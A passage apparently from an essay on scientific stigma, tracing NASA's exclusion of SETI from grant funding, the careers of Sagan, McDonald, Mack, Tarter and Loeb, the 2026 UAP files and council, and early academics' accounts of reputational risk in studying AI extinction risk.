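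The 2015 strategy can't have caused this change, because it came two years later. On page 150, NASA stated that traditional SETI "is not part of astrobiology", that private sources were funding it well, and that astrobiologists could reasonably keep strong ties with SETI researchers. On page 76, NASA advised astrobiologists to remember that technology might explain something odd about a planet. An astrobiologist who happened to find industrial pollution in a planet's atmosphere could therefore report it, but a SETI scientist who wanted to look for it might not be allowed to apply for a grant. Wright concluded that NASA would "at best, tolerate" the idea of alien technology.

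This is boundary work in Gieryn's sense, since the distinction determined who could compete for money. The only reason NASA gave in the strategy was private funding, and nothing in the sentence shows that fear of ridicule was behind the distinction. Tarter and colleagues think it was, and write that after 1993 SETI became a "4-letter S-word" at NASA headquarters.

Wright also wrote that in the calls for 2015, 2016 and 2017 NASA mentioned SETI only under "exclusions", which is slightly too strong for 2017. In that year's exobiology call, NASA repeated the exclusion in one place but invited research on "nonradio 'technosignatures'" from distant planets in another, so an applicant could have read the call either way.

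Congress had barred NASA from SETI research for one year. In 2001 Ed Weiler, the head of NASA's science office, told a House subcommittee that the ban was over and that SETI proposals could compete like any others. Seventeen years later, some NASA officials still thought there might be a ban, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of SETI Institute* (2019). The auditors looked for a legal restriction and found none. They couldn't tell whether NASA had neglected SETI because of this confusion or because it had other priorities.

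The National Science Foundation also banned funding for SETI. It included the ban in its yearly guide for applicants after 1993 and removed it in 2000 under pressure from Congress. Some politicians were thus the first to ask the agencies to return to SETI, after other politicians had frightened them away from it.

### The two budgets

NASA's astrobiology budget for 2015 was $57.5 million, according to a news report on a hearing that September, reposted on a German site as *NASA Astrobiology-Strategie kurz vor dem Abschluss*. In recent years it has been about $65 million. Margot, who polled SETI scientists and consulted NASA's records of awards, counted 11 grants for technosignature research between 1994 and 2024, worth a total of $4.19 million. Astrobiology therefore received nearly 14 times as much in 2015 alone as technosignature research did in 31 years. Margot also calculated that the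 grants made up 0.0007 per cent of NASA's funding from Congress over the period.

These figures aren't directly comparable. Much of the astrobiology money pays for chemistry, geology and the study of early life on Earth, so grants to look for biosignatures alone would total less. Margot's figures also leave out the proposals that NASA rejected. If very few SETI scientists applied, we can learn little from a low total about how reviewers treated those who did. In January 2024, Wright, Elowitz and colleagues (2024), in *SAG Proposal*, told NASA's exoplanet advisers that there was "not a lot of proposal pressure" in the field. They added that vague or exclusionary wording, or contradictory advice from NASA staff and reviewers, had put off many people who wanted to apply.

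Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025) draw a bigger contrast in *From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence*, an openly partisan paper. SETI gets almost no federal money, they write, while the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a planned space telescope that will look for signs of life on 25 chosen planets, will cost over $10 billion. They also write that the telescope will have no ability to detect intelligence. That seems wrong, because a telescope that can measure oxygen in a planet's air might also detect some industrial gases. Wright and colleagues list this overlap among their reasons for combining the two searches.

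In 2018 the SETI Institute held 85 NASA awards worth about $81 million, for work on exoplanets, planetary moons, bacteria and education, including a space science badge for Girl Scouts. By its own count, NASA had spent only $1.6 million in 25 years, on three grants, for the direct search for alien signals. Reviewers were evidently willing to fund the institute's scientists as long as they were studying something else, so any stigma by association attached much more to the topic than to the people.

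### Wright's case and the answers to it

Wright wrote his 2018 paper for the National Academies, which were then advising NASA on a new astrobiology strategy. He began with NASA's definition of the field, which includes the future of life. He argued that technology is an obvious part of that future on Earth, so looking for it elsewhere must be astrobiology. Tarter and colleagues add the example of the Galileo spacecraft. When it flew past Earth on its way to Jupiter, scientists used its instruments to check whether they could detect life here, and some of the strongest evidence was radio transmissions.

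Tarter and colleagues accept that an agency may turn down any particular proposal, and object only to its ruling out a whole class in advance. NASA could agree that the definition of astrobiology covers SETI and still decline to fund it, because being covered by the definition doesn't make a topic a priority. That would justify scoring SETI proposals low, but NASA was refusing to evaluate them at all. I find no good answer to this objection in NASA's documents.

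Wright thought that avoiding public censure was probably one of NASA's motives, and urged the Academies to insist that the giggle factor must not influence scientific priorities. A year later, he wrote that Bryan had quietly let NASA know that any future SETI programme would put the agency's entire budget at risk. This gave the officials a reasonable defence, since anyone responsible for other people's grants could hardly ignore such a warning, whatever they thought of SETI. The defence was weaker by 2013, because Bryan had left the Senate 12 years earlier and NASA had invited SETI proposals in 2010 and 2011.

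Another worry was that SETI produces nothing unless it finds aliens. Wright replied that it has been involved in important discoveries, including pulsars, which their discoverers half-jokingly labelled "LGM" for little green men. This example is weaker than it looks, because Jocelyn Bell found the first pulsar with a telescope built to study quasars, and aliens were only a passing hypothesis. Fast radio bursts, millisecond flashes from distant galaxies, are a better example. The inspector general's auditors noted that the privately funded Breakthrough Listen team had used machine learning to detect 72 new bursts from a single source.

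Decades of silence might also mean that there is nothing to find. If the search has barely begun, as Wright maintains, a sceptical funder could reply that nobody can estimate the cost of an answer. Margot's project shows that a search can, in the meantime, limit how common transmitters could be. If astronomers check *n* stars and find no transmitter, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true proportion of stars with one is below about 3/*n*. His group has observed more than 70,000 stars. Allowing for signals that the software would miss, he calculates that fewer than about 1 in 16,000 stars within 20,000 light-years has a transmitter that his search could detect. This result is useful but narrow, because it covers only transmitters that broadcast towards the Earth all the time, in one band of frequencies, with an effective power over 2,000 times that of the old Arecibo radar.

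NASA's stated reason for excluding SETI was that it had private funding. Wright considered this irrelevant to scientific merit, and Eldadi and colleagues call it circular, since donors stepped in only because the government had pulled out. However the situation arose, an agency that can afford only some of the good proposals has reason to ask where its money would make the most difference. But donors paid mostly for radio searches, so their funding gave NASA no grounds for excluding searches for pollution or for waste heat from giant structures. In 2017, NASA allowed non-radio searches, a position that the argument from private funding could support.

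Some people also regard technosignatures as more speculative than biosignatures. Wright quoted Chyba and Hand's reply to Simpson and said that it works just as well as a defense of SETI. The best response to Wright is that microbes have existed on Earth for billions of years but radio transmitters for little more than a century, so a visitor arriving at a random moment would almost certainly have found life without technology. NASA accepted in its 2003 roadmap that technology is probably much rarer than life, but added that signs of technology may stand out more clearly. Wright also pointed out that spacefaring life could spread from star to star. Nobody has the data to say which of these considerations matters most.

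Finally, Wright rejected the objection that SETI is a job for radio telescopes on the ground and leaves little for NASA to do. SETI scientists had already searched archival data from several NASA spacecraft. They looked for waste heat in data from the infrared telescope WISE, and for large artificial structures in data from Kepler, which watched stars for the dimming caused by passing planets. These searches answer only part of the objection, because the National Science Foundation, which pays for telescopes on the ground, is still a more natural sponsor than NASA for big radio surveys.

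Wright's arguments strongly support letting SETI scientists compete for funding, but they give much weaker support for any particular share of the money, which he did not ask for. Vidal and colleagues, however, argue that the two kinds of search should get equal resources.

### A word with fewer antibodies

Tarter coined the word "technosignature" in 2007, modeled on "biosignature". Wright explains that people in and around NASA had been using "SETI" to mean a method of searching by radio, the SETI Institute, and the whole effort to find technological life. At a NASA workshop in September 2018, Michael New, the agency's deputy associate administrator for research, said that in his personal view "technosignatures" was "freighted with less history" than "SETI" and "doesn't provoke as many antibodies".

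New had no obvious motive for making his own agency look irrational, so his remark is good evidence that the name alone could provoke resistance there. The reason for that resistance is less clear. He associated the old word with the cancelled survey and with radio programmes, and did not mention flying saucers, so officials may have been wary because of a past political defeat rather than because they found the subject ridiculous.

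NASA's previous new name for the search, the High Resolution Microwave Survey, left out its purpose. "Technosignature" makes the aim explicit and links it to something NASA already funded. Politicians also adopted the word. In April 2018 Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act of 2018* (2018), which would have directed NASA to make at least $10 million available for technosignature searches in each of two years. Even one year's minimum would have been more than double what NASA spent on these searches in total between 1994 and 2024.

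The House Science Committee approved the bill by 26 votes to 7, but it died on the House calendar that December, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan (2018). NASA had already held the September workshop to prepare for the bill. *The search for extraterrestrial intelligence is getting a signal boost* (Davis, 2018) reported the meeting as a sign of the agency's renewed interest. SETI scientists used the workshop to show officials how much exclusionary wording the grant calls contained. Wright and the NASA exoplanet scientist Dawn Gelino edited the workshop's report, *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018). NASA then removed most of the exclusions and, early in 2019, invited technosignature proposals in its exoplanet and exobiology programmes.

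NASA was still unenthusiastic about SETI. When its managers saw a draft of the inspector general's audit, they complained that the tone implied NASA should fund such searches, and the auditors revised it. The managers also argued that astronomers' once-a-decade surveys had praised SETI in 2001 and 2010 without recommending that NASA pay for it. Wright found it perverse to use praise as a reason for refusing money. But the managers had read the surveys correctly, and NASA does take its priorities from them.

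Wright therefore put his hopes in the next survey. "We're not even writing proposals; we're asking for permission to write proposals," he told the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing. Eldadi and colleagues complain that the survey left the search to private funders.

### Since the first grants

Penn State, where Wright works, described NASA's 2019 grant to Adam Frank's team as the agency's first external grant to look for technosignatures other than radio signals. A grant to Margot's radio project followed in 2021.

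In 2022 NASA tightened the rules again. Its exoplanet programme would now accept a technosignature proposal only if the applicants showed convincingly that their main aim was to advance exoplanet science. Margot says that this severely limits the opportunities, since SETI isn't inherently about planets. He is an interested party, and his project runs mainly on gifts from a few donors. An exoplanet programme might reasonably set such a requirement, but no other NASA programme was an obvious place to submit other SETI proposals. Wright had noted in 2019 that some SETI scientists look at other galaxies, the whole sky or objects in our own solar system, and so had nowhere to apply.

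The rule didn't exclude SETI entirely. In December 2024 the same exoplanet programme gave a Penn State team $480,000 over three years to look for alien radio and laser signals. Pinchen Fan, a doctoral student, leads the project under Wright's supervision. Ten years earlier, it would have been very unlikely for a student to lead a federally funded search of this kind.

Wright has since warned that cuts to federally funded science endanger his research, Penn State reported. Unlike Bryan's amendment, such cuts also affect people who study microbes and planets, and they can take money from SETI even if nobody ridicules it. A field with a handful of grants is still more exposed than one with hundreds, since losing two or three could end most of its federal support.

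### Did keeping its distance help astrobiology?

Wright and colleagues told NASA's exoplanet advisers that the agency had "learned its lesson" in 1993. They said it became averse to searching for technology because it wanted to avoid angering Congress, while it supported the rest of astrobiology with institutes, conferences and grants. Their account could be read to mean that astrobiology prospered because NASA had dropped SETI.

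The dates don't fit that conclusion well. NASA sent biology experiments to Mars in 1976, just as it was starting to fund SETI, and around 1980 it paid for SETI out of the exobiology budget. It included alien technology in its astrobiology roadmaps in 2003 and 2008, and in 2008 it also selected a team for its Astrobiology Institute whose proposal had a SETI component. NASA didn't explicitly exclude SETI until 2013, when astrobiology had been an established field for well over a decade.

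Data and missions explain more of the difference between the two fields. Astrobiologists had no more evidence of aliens than SETI scientists did, but they had Martian rocks, subsurface oceans and thousands of planets to study. They also gave NASA scientific reasons to build spacecraft it already wanted to build. SETI's main instrument was a radio telescope on the ground, and apart from false alarms, its researchers had little to report except that they had detected no signals.

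Keeping astrobiology separate from SETI may have helped the field in the late 1990s. Bryan was still in the Senate when NASA left technology out of its first astrobiology roadmap, and his jokes could have hurt a young field already associated with a disputed meteorite. Even then, NASA only needed to keep quiet about SETI. By the time it barred SETI scientists from applying for funding, the House was more likely to ask why NASA wasn't looking for alien intelligence than to punish it for looking.

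## Individual careers: what happened to scientists who studied aliens or UFOs

Carl Sagan, who talked Proxmire out of opposing SETI, is the scientist people most often name as a victim of prejudice against the subject. Harvard refused him tenure in the 1960s, and the National Academy of Sciences rejected him for membership in 1992. Both events are undisputed, but the reasons for them are less clear and probably differed.

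### Sagan at Harvard

Sagan became an assistant professor of astronomy at Harvard in the early 1960s. His doctoral thesis had attributed Venus's extreme heat to a greenhouse effect, but he had also written early papers on possible life on Mars and other planets. Morrison (2014), a former student of Sagan's, recalls in *Carl Sagan*, a memoir for the Academy, that many astronomers then placed planetary studies on the fringes of respectable science and considered exobiology "beyond the pale". Biologists were more encouraging.

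*The Sagan Files*, a Cornell Alumni Magazine article about Sagan's archive, mentions "murmurs" at the time of Harvard's refusal that exobiology had no subject matter, which was Simpson's complaint in 1964. This is hearsay, and there is better evidence for another cause. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate who had been one of Sagan's mentors at Chicago, had written negative references describing Sagan's research as wordy, often useless and not to be trusted. The article attributes Harvard's decision and a rejection by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to these letters. Urey apologized in 1973, writing that he had been "completely wrong". When Urey died in 1981, Sagan wrote in an obituary that Urey had once blocked the tenure of a young scientist, whom Sagan didn't name, and had later asked to be forgiven.

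In 1953 Urey's student Stanley Miller had made amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, by passing sparks through gases meant to resemble the early Earth's atmosphere. Urey was therefore probably objecting to the way Sagan worked rather than to his interest in exobiology. Urey's letters don't show what Harvard's astronomers thought of the topic. Morrison writes that Sagan's outgoing personality and his interest in subjects outside the usual curriculum set him apart from them, so both may have counted against him. Harvard also seldom promoted its own assistant professors in those years, whatever they studied.

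Sagan's fame explains little of this decision, because he wasn't yet very famous. The public came to his lectures at Harvard, and in 1966 he published *Intelligent Life in the Universe* with the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii. But he didn't appear on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show* until 1973, and his television series *Cosmos* didn't begin until 1980.

Cornell appointed Carl Sagan an associate professor with tenure in January 1968. The provost had reservations, but the astronomer Thomas Gold, who was building up the department, assured the provost that he would never regret it. If there was prejudice against exobiology, evidently not every leading department shared it. Sagan did most of his famous work at Cornell.

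### The Academy's vote

When the Academy voted on Sagan, he had published some 300 papers and was one of the best-known scientists in the world. The most specific account of the vote is *Popular & Pilloried*, a tribute to Sagan by the physicist and novelist Benford. It reports that the astronomers voted for him and that the opposition came from other sections, notably the particle physicists, some of whom disliked his public persona.

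Sagan's colleagues seem to have punished him more for his popularity than for studying aliens. Frank Drake, who conducted the first SETI search, was already a member of the Academy, as was Joshua Lederberg, a founder of exobiology. If contempt for alien research had been the main cause, astronomers would probably have been at least as hostile as other scientists, since SETI competed with them for money and telescopes. In an article for the Center for Inquiry (2007), Morrison writes that Sagan recognized his talent for popularizing science and decided to make it a major part of his career.

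But this account comes from an admirer, and only the voters knew their own reasons. In a passage published by Skeptic (2009), Benford recalls a leading particle physicist telling him that the Academy would vote the same way if it could consider Sagan again.

Some of those who voted against Sagan may have had political reasons. In the 1980s he warned that soot from a nuclear war could darken and cool the Earth, and he opposed President Reagan's missile defence programme. Morrison says the dispute over this "nuclear winter" made Sagan many enemies, and Sagan clashed repeatedly with the physicist Edward Teller. Other voters may have thought his research too thin. Morrison calls him an "idea person" who usually left the details to others, but also credits him with a major part in founding planetary science.

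The Academy saw some value in popular work. Gizmodo's *Why Was Carl Sagan Blackballed from the National Academy of Sciences?* quotes Morrison as saying that public service carries considerable weight in its elections. Two years after rejecting Sagan, the Academy gave him its Public Welfare Medal, for popularizing science as well as for his research. But his fame is hard to separate from his interest in aliens, because he had become famous partly by talking about them on television. A physicist who disliked his manner may also have disliked his subject.

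### McDonald and Mack

Sagan also discussed UFOs in public without obvious damage to his career. In 1969 he promoted a symposium at the American Association for the Advancement of Science on whether UFOs could be alien spacecraft. In a low-key talk, he emphasized that there was no scientifically acceptable evidence that they were. His case is a small counterexample to Price's reputation trap, although his sceptical conclusion may have protected him.

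James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Arizona, spoke at the same symposium and accused scientists of failing to investigate UFOs properly. He had interviewed hundreds of witnesses and thought alien craft were the least unsatisfactory explanation for some sightings. Knuth, Ailleris and colleagues, who study UAP themselves, list him among their field's prominent figures in *The New Science of Unidentified Aerospace-Undersea Phenomena (UAP)* (2025).

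In March 1971 McDonald testified at a House hearing about planned American supersonic airliners. He argued that exhaust from a fleet of them could thin the ozone layer, letting in more ultraviolet light and causing thousands of extra skin cancers a year. Silvio Conte, the congressman who would joke about tabloids and SETI in 1990, brought up UFOs. He said a man who made such a prediction should have to back up his theory about little men flying around the sky.

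This is an unusually clear case of stigma by association, because McDonald's argument about ozone had nothing to do with UFOs. Despite the mockery, Congress stopped funding the airliner that same month. McDonald's basic concern was reasonable. Three years later, two chemists, who went on to share a Nobel Prize, showed how a different pollutant, the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone.

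McDonald still had his university post when he took his own life in June 1971. Some writers connect his death with the hearing. His marriage was also in trouble, and nobody can establish whether the ridicule contributed.

John Mack was a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School who had won a Pulitzer Prize for a biography of T. E. Lawrence. In the early 1990s he interviewed people who believed that aliens had abducted them, often using hypnosis. In his book *Abduction* (1994), he argued that psychiatry could not explain their experiences away. That year the school's dean appointed a committee, led by a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, to investigate his work. The inquiry lasted more than a year. In 1995 Harvard reaffirmed his freedom to study what he wished, and he remained a professor until his death in 2004.

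A medical school has good reason to ask how one of its doctors treats distressed people. Hypnosis can create false memories, and critics were then making the same complaint about therapists who used it to recover memories of childhood abuse. So the inquiry alone doesn't prove that Harvard found aliens ridiculous. It is unclear whether the dean would have appointed a committee if Mack had used the same methods to study a less embarrassing belief.

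Both men had secure posts before they became known for UFOs. Assistant professors would have had much less protection, but they are also less likely to have taken up the subject, and therefore less likely to appear in histories of it.

### Tarter and the missing students

Jill Tarter had a long and successful career in SETI. She earned her doctorate at Berkeley in 1975 for conventional astrophysics, including work on the failed stars she named "brown dwarfs". She then joined NASA's search as it was starting, became its project scientist, and led SETI research at the SETI Institute until 2012. After Congress cancelled NASA's programme in 1993, private donors paid for most of her work.

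Sagan partly based the heroine of his novel *Contact* on Jill Tarter, which suggests that a career in SETI could bring admiration as well as jokes. The clearest drawback for Tarter was the time she spent raising money. Her field also suffered because the institute where she worked doesn't award doctorates, whereas a professor at a research university can train several successors over a career if there are grants to support them.

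Wright warned in 2018 that there were only "a handful of SETI practitioners and virtually no pipeline to train more". His later count of five American doctorates supports his warning. He argued that too little money left the field with too few advocates to win more. The National Academies had asked scientists for papers on what to fund, and he expected few of them to be about SETI for the same reason. He asked the Academies not to mistake this small number for a lack of merit.

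He called the loop a "negative feedback", though an engineer would call it positive because each round worsens the shortage. New money or new teaching could break the loop. According to Vidal and colleagues, Wright's 2026 textbook is meant to establish SETI as an academic discipline that universities can teach.

Sagan, Tarter and Wright all earned doctorates on other subjects before becoming known for SETI. Scientists who do this have other work to fall back on and a reputation that can survive some ridicule, so successful SETI careers are a poor guide to the risk for someone who starts in the field. Setbacks are also better documented for famous people, because biographers investigate them. Sagan's papers fill 1,705 boxes at the Library of Congress, but an unknown assistant professor who lost a job probably left no public record, and a student who chose another subject had no setback to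 record.

We also don't know how these careers would have gone if the scientists hadn't studied aliens. Sagan might have won tenure at Harvard and become a respected expert on the atmosphere of Venus. Harvard might equally have denied him tenure anyway, and without exobiology he would probably never have been offered *Cosmos*. We can't tell from a few life stories how often the subject harms a career, so surveys of how academics would vote on tenure are useful.

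### Loeb and the interstellar objects

Avi Loeb's case is harder to judge because he was near the top of his profession before he said much about aliens. He had written hundreds of papers, many on black holes and the first galaxies, and he chaired Harvard's astronomy department for nearly a decade, until 2020.

In 2017 astronomers discovered 'Oumuamua, the first interstellar object seen passing through our solar system. It accelerated slightly in a way that gravity could not explain. Escaping gas often pushes comets like this, but nobody saw any gas. In 2018 Loeb and his colleague Shmuel Bialy proposed that sunlight was pushing it. For sunlight to cause the observed acceleration, the object could have only about one kilogram of mass for each square metre facing the Sun, which implies a sheet less than a millimetre thick. Loeb suggested that it could be an alien spacecraft's light sail, a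 thin sheet pushed by sunlight.

The calculation is sound, but it only shows what the object must have been like if sunlight caused the acceleration. Caleb Scharf, then director of astrobiology at Columbia, replied in *The Alien-Haunted World* (Nautilus, 2021) that known processes could explain the acceleration. One possibility was that 'Oumuamua was a chunk of frozen nitrogen from a distant world like Pluto. None of the natural explanations satisfied everybody. But Szocik and Loeb accept, in *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026), the philosopher Christopher Cowie's point that a weak natural explanation can still be better than an artificial one.

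Loeb made similar claims about 3I/ATLAS, the third known interstellar object, which astronomers discovered in 2025. Sky at Night Magazine's *Who is Avi Loeb?* says that most scientists reject his analysis. The object gave off gas and dust as comets do, and its unusual composition is consistent with having formed somewhere very cold. It received a 4 on the Loeb Scale, which runs from ordinary natural objects to confirmed technology. Alien technology becomes a formal candidate at that level, but Szocik and Loeb stress that a 4 is a reason to make more observations, not a probability that the object is artificial.

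SETI scientists checked 3I/ATLAS for radio signals. The Quantum Record reports that a team observed it for more than seven hours and detected nearly 74 million candidate signals. After the team removed human interference and signals that didn't match the object's motion, about 200 were left, all from technology on Earth or in orbit around it.

This search is some evidence against Loeb's complaint that astronomers refuse to consider such ideas. He has accused them of "groupthink", and in a public webinar in February 2021 he said that anyone who suggested alien technology was "bullied and ridiculed". Tarter objected that he was throwing "the entire scientific culture under the bus". She said SETI scientists demanded extraordinary evidence partly to distinguish their work from UFO claims and other pseudoscience. She began to say that she didn't feel bullied, but he interrupted her. When he asked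 why she wouldn't join him in arguing for a thousand times more money, she replied that she had been doing so for 40 years. Loeb later apologized for his tone.

The astrophysicist Ethan Siegel, who published a transcript of the exchange in Big Think, is not a neutral source, because he believed he was the unnamed "blogger" Loeb attacked in it. He also quoted several astronomers who criticized Loeb, and kept them anonymous to protect them from professional retaliation. If that precaution was justified, Loeb's critics feared for their careers too.

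Wright suggested looking for signs that giant artificial structures were blocking light from Tabby's Star, which dims irregularly. Some colleagues disliked the publicity, but a leading journal published the idea, and later observations pointed to dust. Wright went on to edit NASA's technosignature report and supervise a NASA-funded project. He had treated aliens as an unlikely explanation to be tested. Loeb, by contrast, often takes his claims to the public before peer review, and he blamed the lack of enthusiasm for his idea on his colleagues' character. Two astronomers are too few to prove much, but the contrast suggests that colleagues were reacting to Loeb's conduct as well as his topic.

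Tarter and others say that Loeb harms careful researchers by misrepresenting them. Scharf cites a *New York Times* column on why scientists supposedly weren't looking for aliens. It relied on Loeb's views and quoted none of the people who were looking. It is less clear that Loeb has cost them money. NASA awarded new SETI grants in 2021 and 2024, when he was often in the news, though it might have awarded more without him.

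Loeb has lost standing with many astronomers, but he has kept his Harvard professorship. He leads the Galileo Project, which searches for alien technology, and in 2026 he gained an audience in the White House.

### The council and the files

The UAP Science Advisory Council began work in May 2026 with Loeb as its chairman. It is meant to advise the government on unexplained sightings and help agencies decide whether they threaten national security (DefenseScoop, *New science advisory council forms to help US government*, 2026). It has more than a dozen members, including scientists and UFO activists (Associated Press, *Harvard professor with polarizing alien theories is picked to lead*, 2026). One member, Timothy Gallaudet, is a retired admiral who claims that the United States has recovered crashed craft.

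Loeb says he starts from the assumption that UAP are made by humans. Steve Desch, an astrophysicist at Arizona State University, told the Associated Press that the government would get no closer to an answer "with him in charge". Desch complained that Loeb shunned the established science of looking for life beyond Earth. Others on the council are more sceptical than Loeb, including Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine. Kovac (2026) interviewed Shermer for *The White House goes all in on aliens*, and he expects none of the exotic explanations to turn out to be true.

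The appointment brings Loeb prestige but little power. Kovac reports that the council has no budget apart from some travel expenses, and no access to classified material. The identities of the officials on the board it advises are secret, apparently even from some council members. David (2026) reports in *The US government is 'sincere in its efforts to understand UAP'* that the council asked the Pentagon for more than 50 videos, images and other records after its first meeting, and that by September it had met privately at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

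Meanwhile, the government has been publishing its UFO files since 8 May 2026, on President Trump's orders. By August it had released more than 450 official reports in four batches, some dating back to the mid-20th century. In a 1948 report, two boys in Minnesota described a grey disc that landed in their yard, whistled like a kettle and flew off. The sixth batch, in September, included papers from a secretive military programme that had studied aerospace threats (CBS News, *Pentagon releases more UFO files, including documents on secretive military program*, 2026). The eighth, on 20 November, contained three videos from the Middle East and numerous documents (Anderson, *Pentagon UAP files part 8*, 2026). Officials promised more (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Publishes Eighth Release of Declassified UFO Files on WAR.GOV/UFO*, 2026).

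The Pentagon office that investigates UAP says it has seen no evidence of alien life. Even so, the releases show that UFOs are no longer too embarrassing for a president. Some politicians remain nervous, and at a Senate forum in June, according to Kluger, speakers acknowledged that talking about flying saucers could still hurt their reputations.

### Why SETI keeps its distance

SETI scientists have good reason to fear being confused with people who study UFOs, since politicians used that confusion against them. Tarter's remark to Loeb about pseudoscience is a frank example of boundary work. But SETI scientists also have a scientific reason to keep their distance. A radio astronomer who detects an odd signal can point the telescope at the same star again and ask another observatory to check. Knuth and colleagues concede that UAP are neither repeatable nor controllable, so researchers have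 to set up instruments and wait, but they answer that the same is true of earthquakes and supernovae. However, scientists know that earthquakes and supernovae happen, and have good recordings of many of them.

In a passage quoted by FirstPrinciples, Beatriz Villarroel, a Swedish astronomer who studies UAP, gives "a general lack of robust evidence" as a reason for the stigma around her field. Knuth and colleagues put more of the blame on scientists and officials, who they say prevented research by dismissing witnesses for over 70 years. Both explanations may be right, because a subject with poor data attracts few scientists who could collect better data. This resembles Wright's loop, although SETI started with better instruments and methods.

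Some academics want to bring the two subjects together. Durham University's *International academics and professionals urge House Of Lords to recommend support* (2025) describes a submission in which the law professor Michael Bohlander and 18 others asked a British parliamentary committee to support both. Vidal and colleagues include UAP in their review of technosignatures because, they reason, a probe able to cross interstellar space could also enter our atmosphere. They call the Earth perhaps the hardest place to search, partly for sociological and psychological reasons. In Columbia Magazine's *How Seriously Should We Take UFO Sightings?*, David Kipping, who works on SETI at Columbia, said he found the US Navy's UFO videos intriguing but warned that astronomers, too, are prone to wishful thinking.

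Loeb keeps interstellar objects and UAP separate in some of his academic work. In a 2026 paper on interstellar objects, he and Szocik exclude UAP from their analysis because such sightings raise "distinct evidential and social questions".

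## First-person accounts: academics who worked on AI risk

AI risk has no counterpart to Bryan's amendment or to the exclusions in NASA's grant calls. Most of the evidence about how colleagues treated the first academics who studied it comes from those academics themselves. They often wrote years later and had a cause to promote. A 2012 press release supports one of their accounts, and an old email complicates another.

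### A "flakey" subject at Cambridge

In the summer of 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price (2013) recalls in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that he had heard of the idea but had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone anyone who knew the software business. Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge. He introduced Tallinn to the astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, and the three planned what became the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

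During those discussions, in the spring of 2012, Price remarked to Rees that some of the issues they wanted to study had a poor reputation and seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said the project was important because that reputation might be leaving serious risks unexamined. Price published the exchange ten years later, but a University of Cambridge announcement from the time shows that he was already worried about reputation. In it, he conceded that some of the ideas could seem like science fiction, and hoped that Cambridge would give them "academic respectability".

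Price describes the centre as a "reputational counterweight". The founders would lend Cambridge's reputation and their own to neglected subjects long enough to find out which deserved attention. Sagan did something similar for SETI in 1982, when he collected 70 scientists' signatures. In both cases the respectability came from people who had built their reputations in other fields.

The plan seems to have worked, at least at Cambridge. In 2015 the centre won a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation to study extreme technological risks, and one of the project's five parts dealt with how scientists treat unconventional ideas. In 2017 the centre held a workshop where researchers described their experiences of working on AI risk, nanotechnology risk, geoengineering and cold fusion. The organisers called these speakers "mavericks". All of them felt they had run into trouble over their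 reputations, so their accounts can't be used to estimate how common such trouble was. AI researchers who were worried about their reputations might also have hesitated to appear alongside people who worked on cold fusion.

Price doesn't report losing anything by taking up the subject, and he and Rees were already near the top of their professions. When Price took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College, colleagues queued to shake Tallinn's hand and thank him for Skype. However, Price also met a Cambridge zoologist who feared deadly designer bacteria but thought AI risk comparatively far-fetched, though the zoologist admitted he was no expert.

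### Krueger in Montreal

David Krueger was a student when he took up the subject, so he had much more to lose. He went to the University of Montreal in 2013 for a master's degree in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which most current AI depends on. As far as he knows, he was the second person ever to enter AI largely out of concern about human extinction. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to machines replacing people, or hadn't really thought about it. He says a few welcomed the prospect and the rest hadn't really thought about it.

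Krueger at first kept quiet, unsure how people would react. Over drinks one day, another student in the laboratory asked what would happen once AI surpassed humans. Krueger replied that it would eat the Earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He tried to explain that a very capable system with ambitious goals might turn the planet's matter, including its inhabitants, into something more useful to it. He says he doesn't remember the conversation well. His answer would have startled people in most fields, so some of the reaction may have been to the wording.

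The argument became public in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines far cleverer than people might wipe out humanity. Krueger recalls that the book annoyed virtually all AI researchers, who considered it ignorant speculation, and that many dismissed it as mere philosophy. One of his supervisors was Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning. Krueger remembers Bengio saying that such fears came from reading too much science fiction, and arguing that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent.

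Bengio also sent the research group a radio interview in which he had played down the danger, together with an article criticizing an open letter about AI from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Krueger answered on the mailing list that he agreed more with the alarmists. The discussion ran to 66 replies, including 21 by Krueger and 11 by Bengio.

Krueger says that in this period virtually everyone he talked to about the risk openly mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of spreading fear. The email thread doesn't contradict that, but it shows that one professor was willing to discuss the subject and wrote 11 messages about it to Krueger, then a master's student. In his first message, Krueger also told the group that the study of risks from very advanced AI was quickly becoming a reputable scientific field. This is better evidence of his view at the time than anything he wrote a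 decade later, although he was trying to win an argument and had a reason to make the subject sound respectable.

Krueger noticed a change in about 2016. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they no longer mocked him. They said that was cool and described their own work on, say, computer vision. If he asked whether they worried about AI destroying the world, they said they didn't really think about it. He compares this to the way people politely change the subject to avoid hearing about a cult member's beliefs.

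He admits he still doesn't know what was happening in these conversations. The comparison with a cult may be right, or the people he talked to may just not have been interested. Scientists at conferences often nod at each other's topics and go back to their own, and someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away has little to ask about it.

Years later, Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field human extinction from AI had been "a taboo topic", and that researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. He said this had set back public discussion by years. This is the most direct first-person account of the link between the subject and career risk. But Krueger was describing other people's fears, and in his opening statement he named nobody who had kept silent. He told the committee that he himself had talked about the risk at every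 chance for over a decade.

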